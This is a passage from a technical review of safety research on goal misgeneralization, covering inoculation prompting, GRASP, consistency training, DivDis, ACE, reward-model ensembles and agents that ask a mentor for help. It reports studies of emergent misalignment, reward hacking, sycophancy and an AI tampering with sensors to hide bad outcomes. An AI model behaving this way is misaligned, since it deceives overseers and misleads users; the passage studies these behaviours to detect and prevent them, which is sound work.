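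This may explain why inoculation has worked well in practice. Anthropic has reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning on its own training environments, and that it has begun to use the method in training Claude. The models learned from their own attempts and reasoned before answering. But the tests for misalignment did not include the inoculation instruction, so the reduction doesn't show how the models would have behaved if something had triggered the suppressed lesson.

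### Finding the unwanted lesson inside the network

Inoculation prompting requires the developer to know about an unwanted lesson before training, but emergent misalignment came as a surprise. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRASP, a method that looks for the unwanted lesson in the network itself. GRASP needs no labels or description of the lesson, and it uses only the original training examples, unlike methods that look for disagreement on new data.

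Their explanation of emergent misalignment starts with a causal diagram, which has two paths:

curator's intent → task → fine-tuned model

curator's intent → persona → fine-tuned model

When someone assembles fine-tuning examples of code with deliberately hidden flaws, every example contains both the task of writing insecure code and the persona of a malicious programmer. The two occur together only because of how that person chose the examples, but fine-tuning strengthens both, and the persona can then affect the model's answers on any subject.

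To separate the persona from the task, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues make three assumptions about the gradients, which are the changes to the network's weights computed from each example. They assume that the persona contributes nearly the same change in every example. They also assume that the task contributes many different changes, because a database vulnerability has little in common with a password left in the code. The third assumption is that the persona's contribution is much larger than the task's, because the original model was unlikely to give malicious answers to ordinary programming requests.

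If these assumptions hold, the persona should account for the strongest single pattern in the total change to the weights. GRASP first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way. For each weight matrix that training has changed, it then calculates the strongest pattern, which consists of an input direction v and an output direction u, each of length 1. Finally, it discards the fine-tuned weights and trains the original model again, removing that pattern from each gradient matrix g:

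g_new = g − (uᵀgv)uvᵀ

In the simplest case, u and v both point along the first coordinate. The formula then sets the top-left entry of g to zero and leaves the others unchanged. GRASP only prevents fine-tuning from making the model rely more on the malicious programmer persona. It doesn't delete the original model's information about such programmers, which may be useful for recognizing insecure code.

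Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that the pattern they find is close to the persona's when the assumptions hold. A perfect match between the two would have a value of 1. If a is the average strength of the persona's contribution, m is the overall size of the task's average contribution, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread, the match is at least

1 − 2m/(a√r)

minus an error that shrinks as the number of examples grows. If the persona's contribution is five times as strong as the task's and the task is spread over 25 directions, the match is at least 0.92 with enough data.

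They tested GRASP on insecure code, subtly wrong medical advice, and Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of which were right-leaning. The first two rows of the table show the share of misaligned answers to general questions, excluding incoherent answers. The third row shows political lean on topics such as immigration, scored from 0 (left) to 1 (right).

| Training data | Unwanted effect, ordinary training | Unwanted effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary training | Task score, GRASP |
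|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Medical advice | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 of 5 | 2.28 of 5 |
| Financial posts | 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 of 5 | 0.99 of 5 |

The financial result is the least convincing. The original model had a political score of 0.336, so GRASP removed only just over half of the shift. The original model also scored 1.69 for the substance of its financial advice, so both kinds of training made the advice worse. The insecure code result is stronger. A version of the method that used labeled answers to find the persona did well at first, but its misalignment rate rose back to 3.3% after a second pass through the data, while GRASP's stayed at zero.

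These tests used general questions, so they don't rule out the conditional misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found with prompts resembling the training data. GRASP also doesn't identify which lesson the developer wants, but assumes that the unwanted lesson produces the strongest pattern. If every training answer is in Spanish and in capitals, the strongest pattern could belong to either trait, and removing it could suppress the one the developer intended to teach. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that developers inspect the pattern before deciding whether to remove it. If the model learns a proxy goal as readily as the intended goal, the proxy's pattern may not stand out at all.

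### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training also needs no labels, because the model's own outputs serve as the training targets. It trains a model to respond the same way to different versions of a prompt, or across several attempts at the same one. If a bad behavior appears only under certain phrasings, making the model more consistent might remove it. But if the model has learned the wrong rule and follows it reliably, consistency training could strengthen that rule.

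In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested this on 108 models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. Two of the behaviors came from fully ambiguous examples like those of Wichers and colleagues: restaurant reviews in which ambiance always went with a high rating, and math problems in which the user was always right. The others were reward hacking and emergent misalignment.

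Two of the seven methods tested use pairs of prompts, such as a plain request to find the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and a message in which the user wrongly suggests 14. One method trains the model to answer the second prompt as it would answer the first, and the other trains it to have similar internal activations for both. The table shows the average percentage-point change in how often the model misbehaved, over 20 runs for each combination.

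| Behavior | Matching answers | Matching activations |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on ambiance | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Agreeing with wrong users | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment became much less common, but agreement with wrong users increased. The other five methods fine-tune a model on answers it has generated and, in most cases, selected or revised. They had broadly similar but smaller effects. Across methods, consistency training did not systematically change how much models relied on ambiance. Training a model to agree with itself provides no new evidence about whether it should trust the user or check the answer, or whether ambiance should affect a rating.

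Africa and Mani suggest that the difference depends on how stable a behavior is. Nearly all sycophantic answers followed the same template of confirmation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. To measure stability, they compared a small and a large model's answers to the same prompts, and found that the answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

Consistency may not be what reduced the cheating, however. In a control experiment, the researchers trained models on one of their own answers to each prompt, with no selection or revision. This also tended to reduce reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but it did not increase sycophancy. Selecting or revising answers therefore seems to have strengthened the wrong rule. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but had almost no effect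 on the instruction-tuned versions. Africa and Mani advise developers to correct stable failures such as sycophancy before consistency training and to test the model again afterwards.

Consistency training is more useful when the developer knows a prompt under which the model already behaves well. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied it to models that had gone through inoculation prompting and were misaligned mainly when the inoculation instruction was present. They collected each model's answers without the instruction, then trained the model to give the same answers when the instruction was present. Misalignment with the instruction fell to nearly zero in three models, and paraphrases of the instruction were also much less likely to trigger it. The developer had to choose which of the model's two ways of behaving the other should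 match.

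## Learning several candidate goals and comparing them

Ordinary training produces one network, which follows one of the many rules that fit its training data. A developer can instead train several networks that all fit the data, find new situations in which they disagree, and use a little extra information to choose between them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a related idea for cases where the reward function may be wrong on the rare levels that distinguish between goals. Future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain on those levels instead of trusting the reward.

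Training networks with different random seeds often isn't enough, because they may all learn the same easy rule. Several methods therefore train the candidates to disagree.

### One network with several heads

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced the DivDis method. In the paper's example, the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier can be right every time by recognizing either the animal or the background. The developer also has unlabeled pictures from the new setting, some of which show cows on sand or camels on grass.

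DivDis uses one network that ends in several small output layers, called heads. The heads share the rest of the network, but each makes its own prediction. Training minimizes

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ D(fᵢ)

where fᵢ is the prediction of head i, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty. L is the usual penalty for wrong answers on the labeled pictures. I is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled pictures, which measures how much one prediction reveals about the other. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mix of labels that a head gives to the unlabeled pictures and the mix that the developer expects.

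Suppose the unlabeled pictures contain equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. The mutual information between the two heads' predictions is 1 bit if both heads classify by background, since each prediction then determines the other, and zero if one head classifies by animal and the other by background.

If training simply rewarded disagreement, one head could give the opposite of the other's answer on every new picture while both relied on the background. The mutual information would then be 1 bit again, so DivDis penalizes this too. The formula includes the last term because a head that labels every new picture "cow" would also have zero mutual information with the others.

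After training, DivDis ranks the unlabeled pictures by how much the heads disagree. A person labels the top few, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most of them right. In the simplest case, one labeled picture of a cow on sand is enough. A person can also choose a head without labeling new pictures, by looking at heat maps that show which regions of a training picture each head relies on.

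### When the misleading cue is always present

Lee and colleagues removed every labeled example that could distinguish the intended feature from a misleading cue, then tested DivDis on the resulting datasets. The table shows accuracy in the worst group, which is the combination of label and cue on which a classifier does worst, such as waterbirds on land. DivDis had two heads and used 16 labels from the new data to choose between them.

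| Intended feature | Misleading cue | Guessing | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | water or land in the background | 50.0% | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| Mouth slightly open | lipstick | 50.0% | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| Face rated attractive | smile | 50.0% | 41.1% | 68.5% |
| Whether one sentence contradicts another | words such as "never" | 33.3% | 22.8% | 71.5% |

With only 4 labels, DivDis did better than two methods that trained on 128 labels from the new data, so the extra labels alone don't explain these results. Training the heads to disagree was essential. When Lee and colleagues trained two separate bird classifiers in the ordinary way and used the same procedure to choose between them, accuracy in the worst group was only 36.0%.

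The benefit was much smaller on a medical task. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show a chest drain, which treats the condition, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the condition. Lee and colleagues measured how often a classifier gives a higher score to an X-ray with the condition than to one without it. For patients who had no drain yet, DivDis raised this figure from 0.717 to 0.737. Lee and colleagues also selected the unlabeled X-rays so that drains appeared in a fixed proportion, which a developer who didn't know about the drains couldn't have done.

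### Two reward functions for the coin game

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), a method from the company Aligned AI, to apply the idea to reinforcement learning. Concept extrapolation means extending the concepts a system learned in training to new situations. It was already the focus of Stuart Armstrong's work at the company when the AXRP podcast interviewed him for *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022).

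The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the far right. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, mostly moving right and receiving no reward, and recorded the first 50 steps in each. ACE compared these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded moments from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right end and one for getting the coin.

A person can choose between the two candidate reward functions by looking at one high-scoring image for each and picking the image that deserves the reward. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, using the chosen function in place of the real reward. The researchers also trained a "prudent" agent, which maximized the average of the two candidates and needed no human choice.

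| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline that moves and jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, candidate chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The baseline does so well because the levels run from left to right. An agent heading for the far end has to pass the coin and often touches it by accident. The standard agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points probably comes from avoiding monsters and lava, which lets it travel further. In one level the standard agent passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turned back for the coin. Scores therefore have to be compared with the baseline, and ACE with a human choice scored 16.20 points above it.

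Armstrong and colleagues describe the coin problem as solved, but their best agent missed the coin in 28% of levels. They give no score for an agent trained with the real reward on randomly placed coins, so it isn't clear how many of these failures come from a lack of skill and how many from an imperfect reward function. ACE was proprietary, and they don't explain how ACE produced the two candidates.

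In this game, a developer could simply have rewarded the agent for getting coins in the new levels. Langosco and colleagues had shown that this works. The experiment is more relevant to situations that nobody can score automatically, but that the agent can observe and that are safe enough for it to explore before it has the right goal.

Averaging the candidates worked because an agent can get the coin and then go right. Averaging is less useful when an agent must give up one goal to achieve the other, because the average then depends on how much reward each candidate happens to assign.

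### How to know which candidate is intended

In the CoinRun result, the method could not determine which of its two candidates was the intended goal, because both fit all the training rewards. A person made the choice, just as people supply the labels in DivDis. Armstrong and colleagues expect agents to eventually make this choice themselves, but an agent could do so only by assuming something more about what people want.

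A single choice between two images provides one bit of information, which is enough to choose between two reward functions but not to check what the chosen function responds to. Suppose all the smiling faces in the training data have a red bar under them and all the frowning faces have a blue one. If a person picks a smiling face with a red bar, the choice fits both a reward for smiles and a reward for red bars. These two candidates disagree only on a smiling face with a blue bar or a frowning face with a red one. Even after a test on such images, the candidate that seems to respond to smiles might be responding to visible teeth.

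Another reader argued that the problem would disappear in very capable systems. An AI system that can do science has to be able to notice when two hypotheses fit the same evidence and test them, so it would notice the ambiguity in its own goal. But noticing the ambiguity doesn't give it a reason to choose the goal the developer intended. An agent that already pursues the right-hand wall could work out that the developer probably meant the coin and still run to the wall.

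The person choosing between the candidates also has to know the right answer. In the example from Friedl and colleagues, if the engineer who labels the code also chose the candidate, the labels would favor one that predicts the engineer's mistakes. Disagreements between the candidates are still useful if they show which few pieces of code need a much more thorough investigation.

### What the new situations have to contain

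Unlabeled data helps only if the candidates can disagree on it. If every new picture shows a cow on grass or a camel on sand, DivDis can't use the pictures to separate the animal from the background. The developer whose simulator can only place coins in cell 5 has the same problem.

A developer who can't collect suitable pictures might be able to generate them. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) trained sets of 100 networks to disagree on images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. This approach requires the generator to produce the combinations of features missing from the labeled data.

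How often the candidates should disagree also matters. DivDis pushes its heads towards independence, which for two equally common labels means disagreeing on half of the new pictures. D-BAT, a similar method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains its models to disagree on new data as much as possible. If the new pictures show only cows on sand and camels on grass, a correct animal classifier and a correct background classifier always disagree. That is ideal for D-BAT, but DivDis penalizes it because each prediction can be inferred from the other. If half of the new pictures show familiar combinations, D-BAT pushes its models to disagree on those too, even though the animal and the background indicate the same label.

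*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed this pattern by varying the unlabeled data. Each method worked best at a different rate of disagreement, and accuracy could fall by up to 30 percentage points at other rates. Adjusting the strength of the penalty or the number of candidates didn't make up for the loss.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, published a version of ACE for classifiers that addresses this problem. The developer specifies only the minimum share of new examples on which the candidates should disagree. Suppose there are 1,000 new pictures and the minimum is 10%. ACE finds the 50 pictures that are most likely to make head 1 answer "cow" and head 2 answer "camel", and reduces the average of

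−log P₁(cow) − log P₂(camel)

over those pictures, where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two heads assign to those answers. It does the same for the 50 pictures most likely to produce the opposite disagreement. This makes the heads more confident where they already tend to disagree, and leaves them free to agree on the other 900 pictures.

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets of images and text with complete correlations. With the minimum set to 10%, ACE did best when the true rate of disagreement was 10%. With the minimum set to 50%, it did best at rates of 50% or more but poorly at lower ones. Developers usually don't know the true rate, so the researchers suggest raising the minimum until the loss on held-out data rises noticeably. However, they used the correct answers to decide how large a rise was too much.

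*On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) shows that two other published loss functions for producing disagreement are not Bayes consistent, so even minimizing them perfectly doesn't guarantee the greatest possible disagreement.

### What happens with more candidates

A selection procedure can't choose a goal that none of the candidates represents. Training many candidates may not solve this, because a flexible network can fit the training data and still label new examples in any way. With two labels, 20 new pictures allow more than a million combinations of answers. Benoit and colleagues prove that even a large and varied set of candidates can miss the right one. For 1,000 new pictures, there can be 1,999 candidates that all fit the training data, even though any two of them differ on at least half of the new pictures and none does better than guessing.

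Two heads are often enough in practice because inductive bias leads networks to meaningful features such as animals and backgrounds. These methods therefore still depend on inductive bias. Benoit and colleagues found that using the second-best combination of network architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and that increasing the number of candidates from two to five didn't close the gap. DivDis did worse with 64 heads than with a few.

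The best choice of network can also depend on the unlabeled data. In one experiment with D-BAT, a simple network reached 89% accuracy and a more complex one reached 57%. When the researchers changed only the unlabeled pictures, the simple network's accuracy fell to 55% and the complex one's rose to 77%.

More heads can help when there are more cues to find. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures made of four smaller images, each of which was enough to predict the label in training. Increasing the number of heads from two to four raised the best accuracy for one cue, photographs of house numbers, from 66.5% to 75.1%. For the hardest cue, small photographs of objects, the best accuracy rose only from 51.5% to 53.4%, barely better than guessing. A network trained on that cue directly reached 68.7%. If the objects had been the intended feature, choosing among those four heads would not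 have given a good classifier, however many extra labels were available.

Choosing between more heads takes somewhat more labels. Lee and colleagues show that with N heads, the number of randomly chosen labels that is enough to find the best head with probability 1 − δ is

m = 2(log 2N − log δ)/Δ²

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best. For a probability of 95% and a difference of 50 percentage points, 36 labels are enough for two heads and 63 for 64 heads. If the difference is only 10 points, even two heads need 877. A larger set of candidates can therefore become much harder to choose from if it contains several that are nearly as good as the best. Labeling the examples with the most disagreement can reduce the number considerably.

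Training many candidates can also take a lot of computation. D-BAT trains a separate network for each one, and Benoit and colleagues decided that testing it with 64 would take too much. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, also name computation as an obstacle to training models to disagree on new data. For small decision trees, *REALITrees* (2026) avoids the search for varied candidates by listing every tree that fits the labeled data almost as well as the best one, which isn't possible for large neural networks. It then uses the trees' disagreements to decide which examples to label next.

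### Detecting false measurements

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to language models, in a task where the candidates differ in a known direction. An AI system acts, and several sensors report whether the outcome is good. The sensors are always right in the labeled data, so the two candidate concepts, "the outcome is good" and "the sensors report a good outcome", agree on all of it. In the new data, the system has sometimes tampered with the sensors to hide a bad outcome.

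This benchmark assumes that the system never tampers when the outcome really is good. Whenever the two concepts disagree, the outcome must therefore be bad, so the developer can keep the candidate that classifies it as bad and doesn't need to label any new cases. The assumption determines which candidate to keep, whereas in the CoinRun experiment a human chose.

On the dataset based on the diamond in the vault, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method. On the other dataset, which consists of generated stories, it did substantially better than the standard baselines but not as well as the best method. Unlike the competing methods, ACE did not use the sensor readings from the new data. Daniels and colleagues suggest this could help against a system skilled enough to leave no trace of failed tampering. But the language models had only 350 million and 1 billion parameters,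 and the method would need another way to choose if a system sometimes tampered when the outcome was good.

They also warn that disagreement alone doesn't always lead to the intended concept. Two heads can learn to disagree because of an unrelated feature while both fit the labeled data.

### Candidate reward models

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a network that learns from human choices which of two answers people prefer. Several reward models can fit the same choices. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten in the same way on the same data and found that their judgments of the same pairs of answers differed, including how much better one answer was than the other.

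*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes the usual response of combining the reward models and lowering the reward for answers whose scores are uncertain. This discourages a language model from exploiting the errors of a single reward model, but it doesn't determine which reward model is right.

Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, use the disagreement to adapt a reward model to a particular user or task. Their method, HyRe, comes from the first author of DivDis. It attaches 100 heads to one reward model and keeps them different by adding the output of a fixed random network to each, without training them to disagree. After a few labeled examples from the new user or task, each head gets a weight proportional to

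e^(−number of errors)

A head that makes one error in five examples therefore counts about seven times as much as a head that makes three. This requires no further training, and the extra heads add less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

The researchers tested HyRe on RewardBench, a set of tests in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers. The table shows overall accuracy for different numbers of labeled examples per test.

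| Reward model | Original | 100 heads, equal weights | 1 example | 5 examples | 10 examples | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 88.4% | 87.1% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 89.7% | 93.1% |
| 8 billion parameters | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 94.7% | 95.0% | 97.2% |

The gains over the original models are modest, and using a single example made the smaller model slightly worse. The researchers calculated the last column using the test answers, and it shows that better combinations of heads existed than those found with a few examples. Most of the benefit of adding heads came from the first 25, with little improvement beyond about 50.

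HyRe was more limited when the new preferences differed greatly from what the heads had learned. On a test of preferences for harmless answers, examples raised its accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7%, while a model fine-tuned on many such preferences reached 73.3%. HyRe also did no better than weighting the heads equally on four datasets where the data itself had changed, such as wildlife photographs from new locations. The researchers suspect that no head or combination of heads represented the right behavior for those datasets.

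*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that even reward models with different pretraining can share some of the same errors. Comparing them can't reveal an error they all make. The paper also cites a 2022 result by Gleave and Irving, who used disagreement among reward models to decide which answers people should label next and found that this worked no better than choosing at random. In DivDis, by contrast, choosing examples by disagreement saved many labels. This may be because DivDis trained its heads to disagree about meaningful features, whereas Gleave and Irving's models differed only because they were trained on different random samples of the same data.

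## Asking for help and acting cautiously

A developer who trains several candidate goals still has to pick one before the agent acts on it. Alternatively, the agent could keep several candidates after deployment. When they call for different actions, it would ask a person what to do, or hold back if nobody can answer. The developer then doesn't have to foresee the situation or recreate it in training. But the agent has to notice that the right action is unclear, and somebody has to know the answer.

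### The training reward as evidence

An early version of this idea treats the training reward as evidence about the goal, not as its definition. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She writes a reward function with maps of grass and dirt in mind, but the robot later encounters lava.

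The method assumes that Alice chose this reward function because it leads to good behavior on the maps she was thinking of. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) describes the designer as someone who knows the true reward function only implicitly. Let w be the weights that the true reward function gives to features such as grass and dirt, and let w̃ be the weights Alice wrote down. If φ̃ lists how much of each feature the robot encounters in training when it follows w̃, then

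P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

where β is larger the better Alice is at designing rewards. With Bayes' rule, the robot can work backwards from w̃ to the probability of each possible w. The training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero and every possible weight on lava stays as likely as it was before.

A robot with this uncertainty can still take risks. Suppose it considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. Their average is zero, so a robot that maximizes expected reward will drive across the lava whenever that is quicker. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of reward functions that fit the evidence and plan for the worst of them. On simple grid maps it reliably avoided lava. It also tended to avoid lava in a harder version, where it had 50 raw measurements of each square, none of which stood for lava. It did worse when a classifier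 trained only on familiar terrain processed the measurements first, because this made it harder to find reward functions that matched the training behavior.

A robot that plans for the worst case will also avoid a pot of gold if there was no gold in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. Their method works only if the reward functions it considers include a reasonable approximation of the true one.

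### When a question is worth its cost

The five-cell corridor shows how much an agent can gain by asking a question. The agent has only seen the coin in cell 5, but now the coin is in cell 2, one step to the agent's left. The agent thinks the goal is equally likely to be the coin or cell 5. In the table, c is the reward the agent loses by asking, and the answer is immediate and correct.

| Choice | Return if the goal is the coin | Return if the goal is cell 5 | Average |
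|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Go right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Ask, then act | 1 − c | 0.9 − c | 0.95 − c |

Acting at once earns at most 0.5 on average, so the agent should ask if the penalty for asking is less than 0.45. If the person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, this limit falls to 0.355. The limit also falls as the agent becomes more confident about the goal, so an agent that is 99% sure the goal is the coin should ask only if the penalty is less than 0.01.

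These numbers hold only if pursuing the wrong goal earns nothing but does no damage. Suppose it also causes harm worth 0.8. Going left then earns only 0.1 on average, and asking is better whenever the penalty for asking is below 0.85. If the harm is greater than 1, acting at once is worse than standing still, which earns zero. The agent should then ask when the penalty is below 0.95 and otherwise do nothing. Serious potential harm can justify asking even when the agent has little doubt. With a harm of 10, the agent that is 99% sure should ask when the penalty is below about 0.11.

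### Agents that asked too late

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried this in the coin game. They trained one agent with the coin at the far right, then tested it with the coin in random places. A second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, stood in for a human helper. At each step, a rule determined whether the first agent chose its own action or took the helper's. The researchers tested each rule on 1,000 levels and compared the rules at equal rates of asking for help. They didn't set a penalty for asking, because how bad asking is compared with making a mistake varies so much between applications.

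Five of the rules had the agent ask for help when it seemed unsure what to do. One of them had it ask when the policy gave even its most likely action an unusually low probability compared with training. All five helped the agent get more coins than it did alone, with no significant difference between them. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall, and rarely when it reached the coin. Asking late only wastes time in this game, but it would have been too late to prevent harm if reaching the wall had done damage.

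Trinh and colleagues then tried to detect unfamiliar observations instead of hesitation, using Deep-SVDD, a method that learns what normal inputs look like and scores new ones by how far they deviate. They applied it to the image on the screen and, separately, to the activity in a late layer of the agent's network. Both versions did better than the rules based on hesitation. But asking for help at random, with the same probability at every step, worked about as well as the better version. They suspect this is because random asking brought in the helper earlier in the level.

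To find out whether better timing was possible, they trained two more programs to decide when to ask for help, this time on the test levels. A developer usually couldn't do this, but it shows how well requests can be timed using the agent's observations. Both programs did far better than any earlier rule. The one given the screen image asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, given only the activity in the agent's network, asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% of the time with it absent, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be.

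This suggests that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all. Some agents may retain a little information about it, since Langosco and colleagues' agents missed a displaced coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. But training didn't require the agent to keep this information, and if the network has discarded it, a detector that relies on that network can't recognize a misplaced coin.

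In a follow-up study by Czempin and colleagues (2026), which Plaut summarizes, the helper took over for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. Two simple rules did best: asking when the probability of the agent's preferred action was low, and asking with a fixed probability at each step. Established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, including Deep-SVDD, did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to hand it to the helper.

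The fixed-probability rule works because the agent is likely to ask for help on levels that take too long. If it asks with a probability of 1% at each step, it has about a 40% chance of having asked by step 50 and a 99% chance by step 500. An agent stuck at the right-hand wall will therefore get help eventually. Plaut points out that this is good enough only because going to the wall is harmless, and proposes a harder test in which the agent dies if it achieves the wrong goal. All the methods in the follow-up had moderate success at best.

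The detectors may have failed because researchers usually test them on much larger changes than a small yellow object appearing in a new place. Unfamiliar situations also differ from those in which the goal is unclear. A new background color is unfamiliar, but the coin goal and the wall goal still require the same action. An agent with both candidate goals could ask for help only when they required different actions, which would avoid many unnecessary questions. It would still need a network that can recognize the coin.

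### What a mentor can guarantee

The theoretical "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why an agent would need help even if it recognized unfamiliar situations perfectly. The agent has to choose between two actions. One leads permanently to a place where it earns 1 at every step, and the other to a place where it earns nothing. It can't find out which is which without trying one, and then it can't go back. If it guesses, its average regret over 1,000 steps is about 500, and the loss per step never shrinks.

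Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable, for example because the environment sometimes resets. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption and gives the agent a mentor who, whenever asked, shows what they would do in the current situation. The agent never sees a reward, so it only has to know when an earlier answer still applies, rather than work out the goal.

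For this they assume "local generalization", which means that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe after action a in situation s, and let m(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two situations s and s′,

|μ(s, m(s)) − μ(s, m(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

where ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the situations and L is a constant. If L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.5, borrowing the mentor's action from s′ changes the probability by at most 0.05.

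The algorithm combines an ordinary learning method with a check for familiarity. The agent keeps a record of the unfamiliar situations in which it asked the mentor for help. At each step, the learning method proposes an action, and the agent finds the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor chose that action. If that situation is within a distance ε of the current one, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action, and records the situation and the action. It also occasionally asks at random so that the learning method keeps improving.

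A wrong proposal that passes the check adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe, because the mentor chose the same action in a similar situation. The learning method makes a limited number of wrong proposals, and the agent uses a smaller ε for longer runs, so the total added risk approaches zero as the number of steps T grows. A catastrophe can reduce total reward by at most about T, so regret relative to the mentor is at most about T times this risk. Regret is therefore sublinear, meaning that the average regret per step also approaches zero. The number of questions is sublinear too, because only so many situations in a limited space can be more than ε apart, and the agent gradually runs out of unfamiliar ones.

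The word "gradually" matters here. If n numbers describe each situation, the bounds on regret per step and on the share of steps with a question both shrink in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n+2))

apart from constants and logarithms. For a million steps, this factor is about 0.03 when n is 1 and 0.53 when n is 10. With n at 10, it doesn't fall to 0.1 until the agent has taken 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues note that starting with a set of recorded examples could improve the bounds considerably, and they don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

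A mentor and local generalization aren't enough by themselves. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general, any algorithm either asks constantly or, in the worst case, is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The guarantees hold if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless.

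The agent also has to measure distances perfectly, and the distance has to reflect what matters. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose sharply above 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat the two spots as similar. The coin game has a more extreme version. If the agent's network doesn't represent the coin, a level with the coin behind the agent can look identical to one with the coin ahead. The distance between the two levels is then zero, so the agent wouldn't ask for help, even though the mentor would go in opposite directions.

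Because the guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, it doesn't protect against the mentor's mistakes. An engineer who misses subtle flaws when labeling code will also miss them when an agent asks for help. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. That result is for environments with a finite number of states.

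### Holding back when nobody can answer

An agent without a mentor might still have the option of not acting. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent with a policy learned in training, which must decide in each new situation whether to follow the policy or abstain. Abstaining always gives a reward of zero, and the agent doesn't find out what would have happened if it had followed the policy. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1, but the reward can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to work in the most familiar situation, and its reward changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

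Some caution is provably necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always follows its policy on the first step, as many standard algorithms would, can have infinite expected regret. But caution can't always succeed. If every situation is extremely unfamiliar, the agent has no safe way to find out whether its policy works there, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

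Between these extremes, the algorithm experiments only where the possible harm from a mistake is limited. Suppose the policy earns 0.5 in the most familiar situation, and its reward can fall by at most 0.2 per unit of distance from there. At a distance of 10, it can't lose more than 1.5. The algorithm sets the maximum distance to the natural logarithm of the number of steps, which is about 7 for 1,000 steps and 14 for a million. It divides the space within that distance into small regions and follows the policy in each one until the results there show that this is harmful. Beyond the maximum distance it always abstains, even though the policy might work well there.

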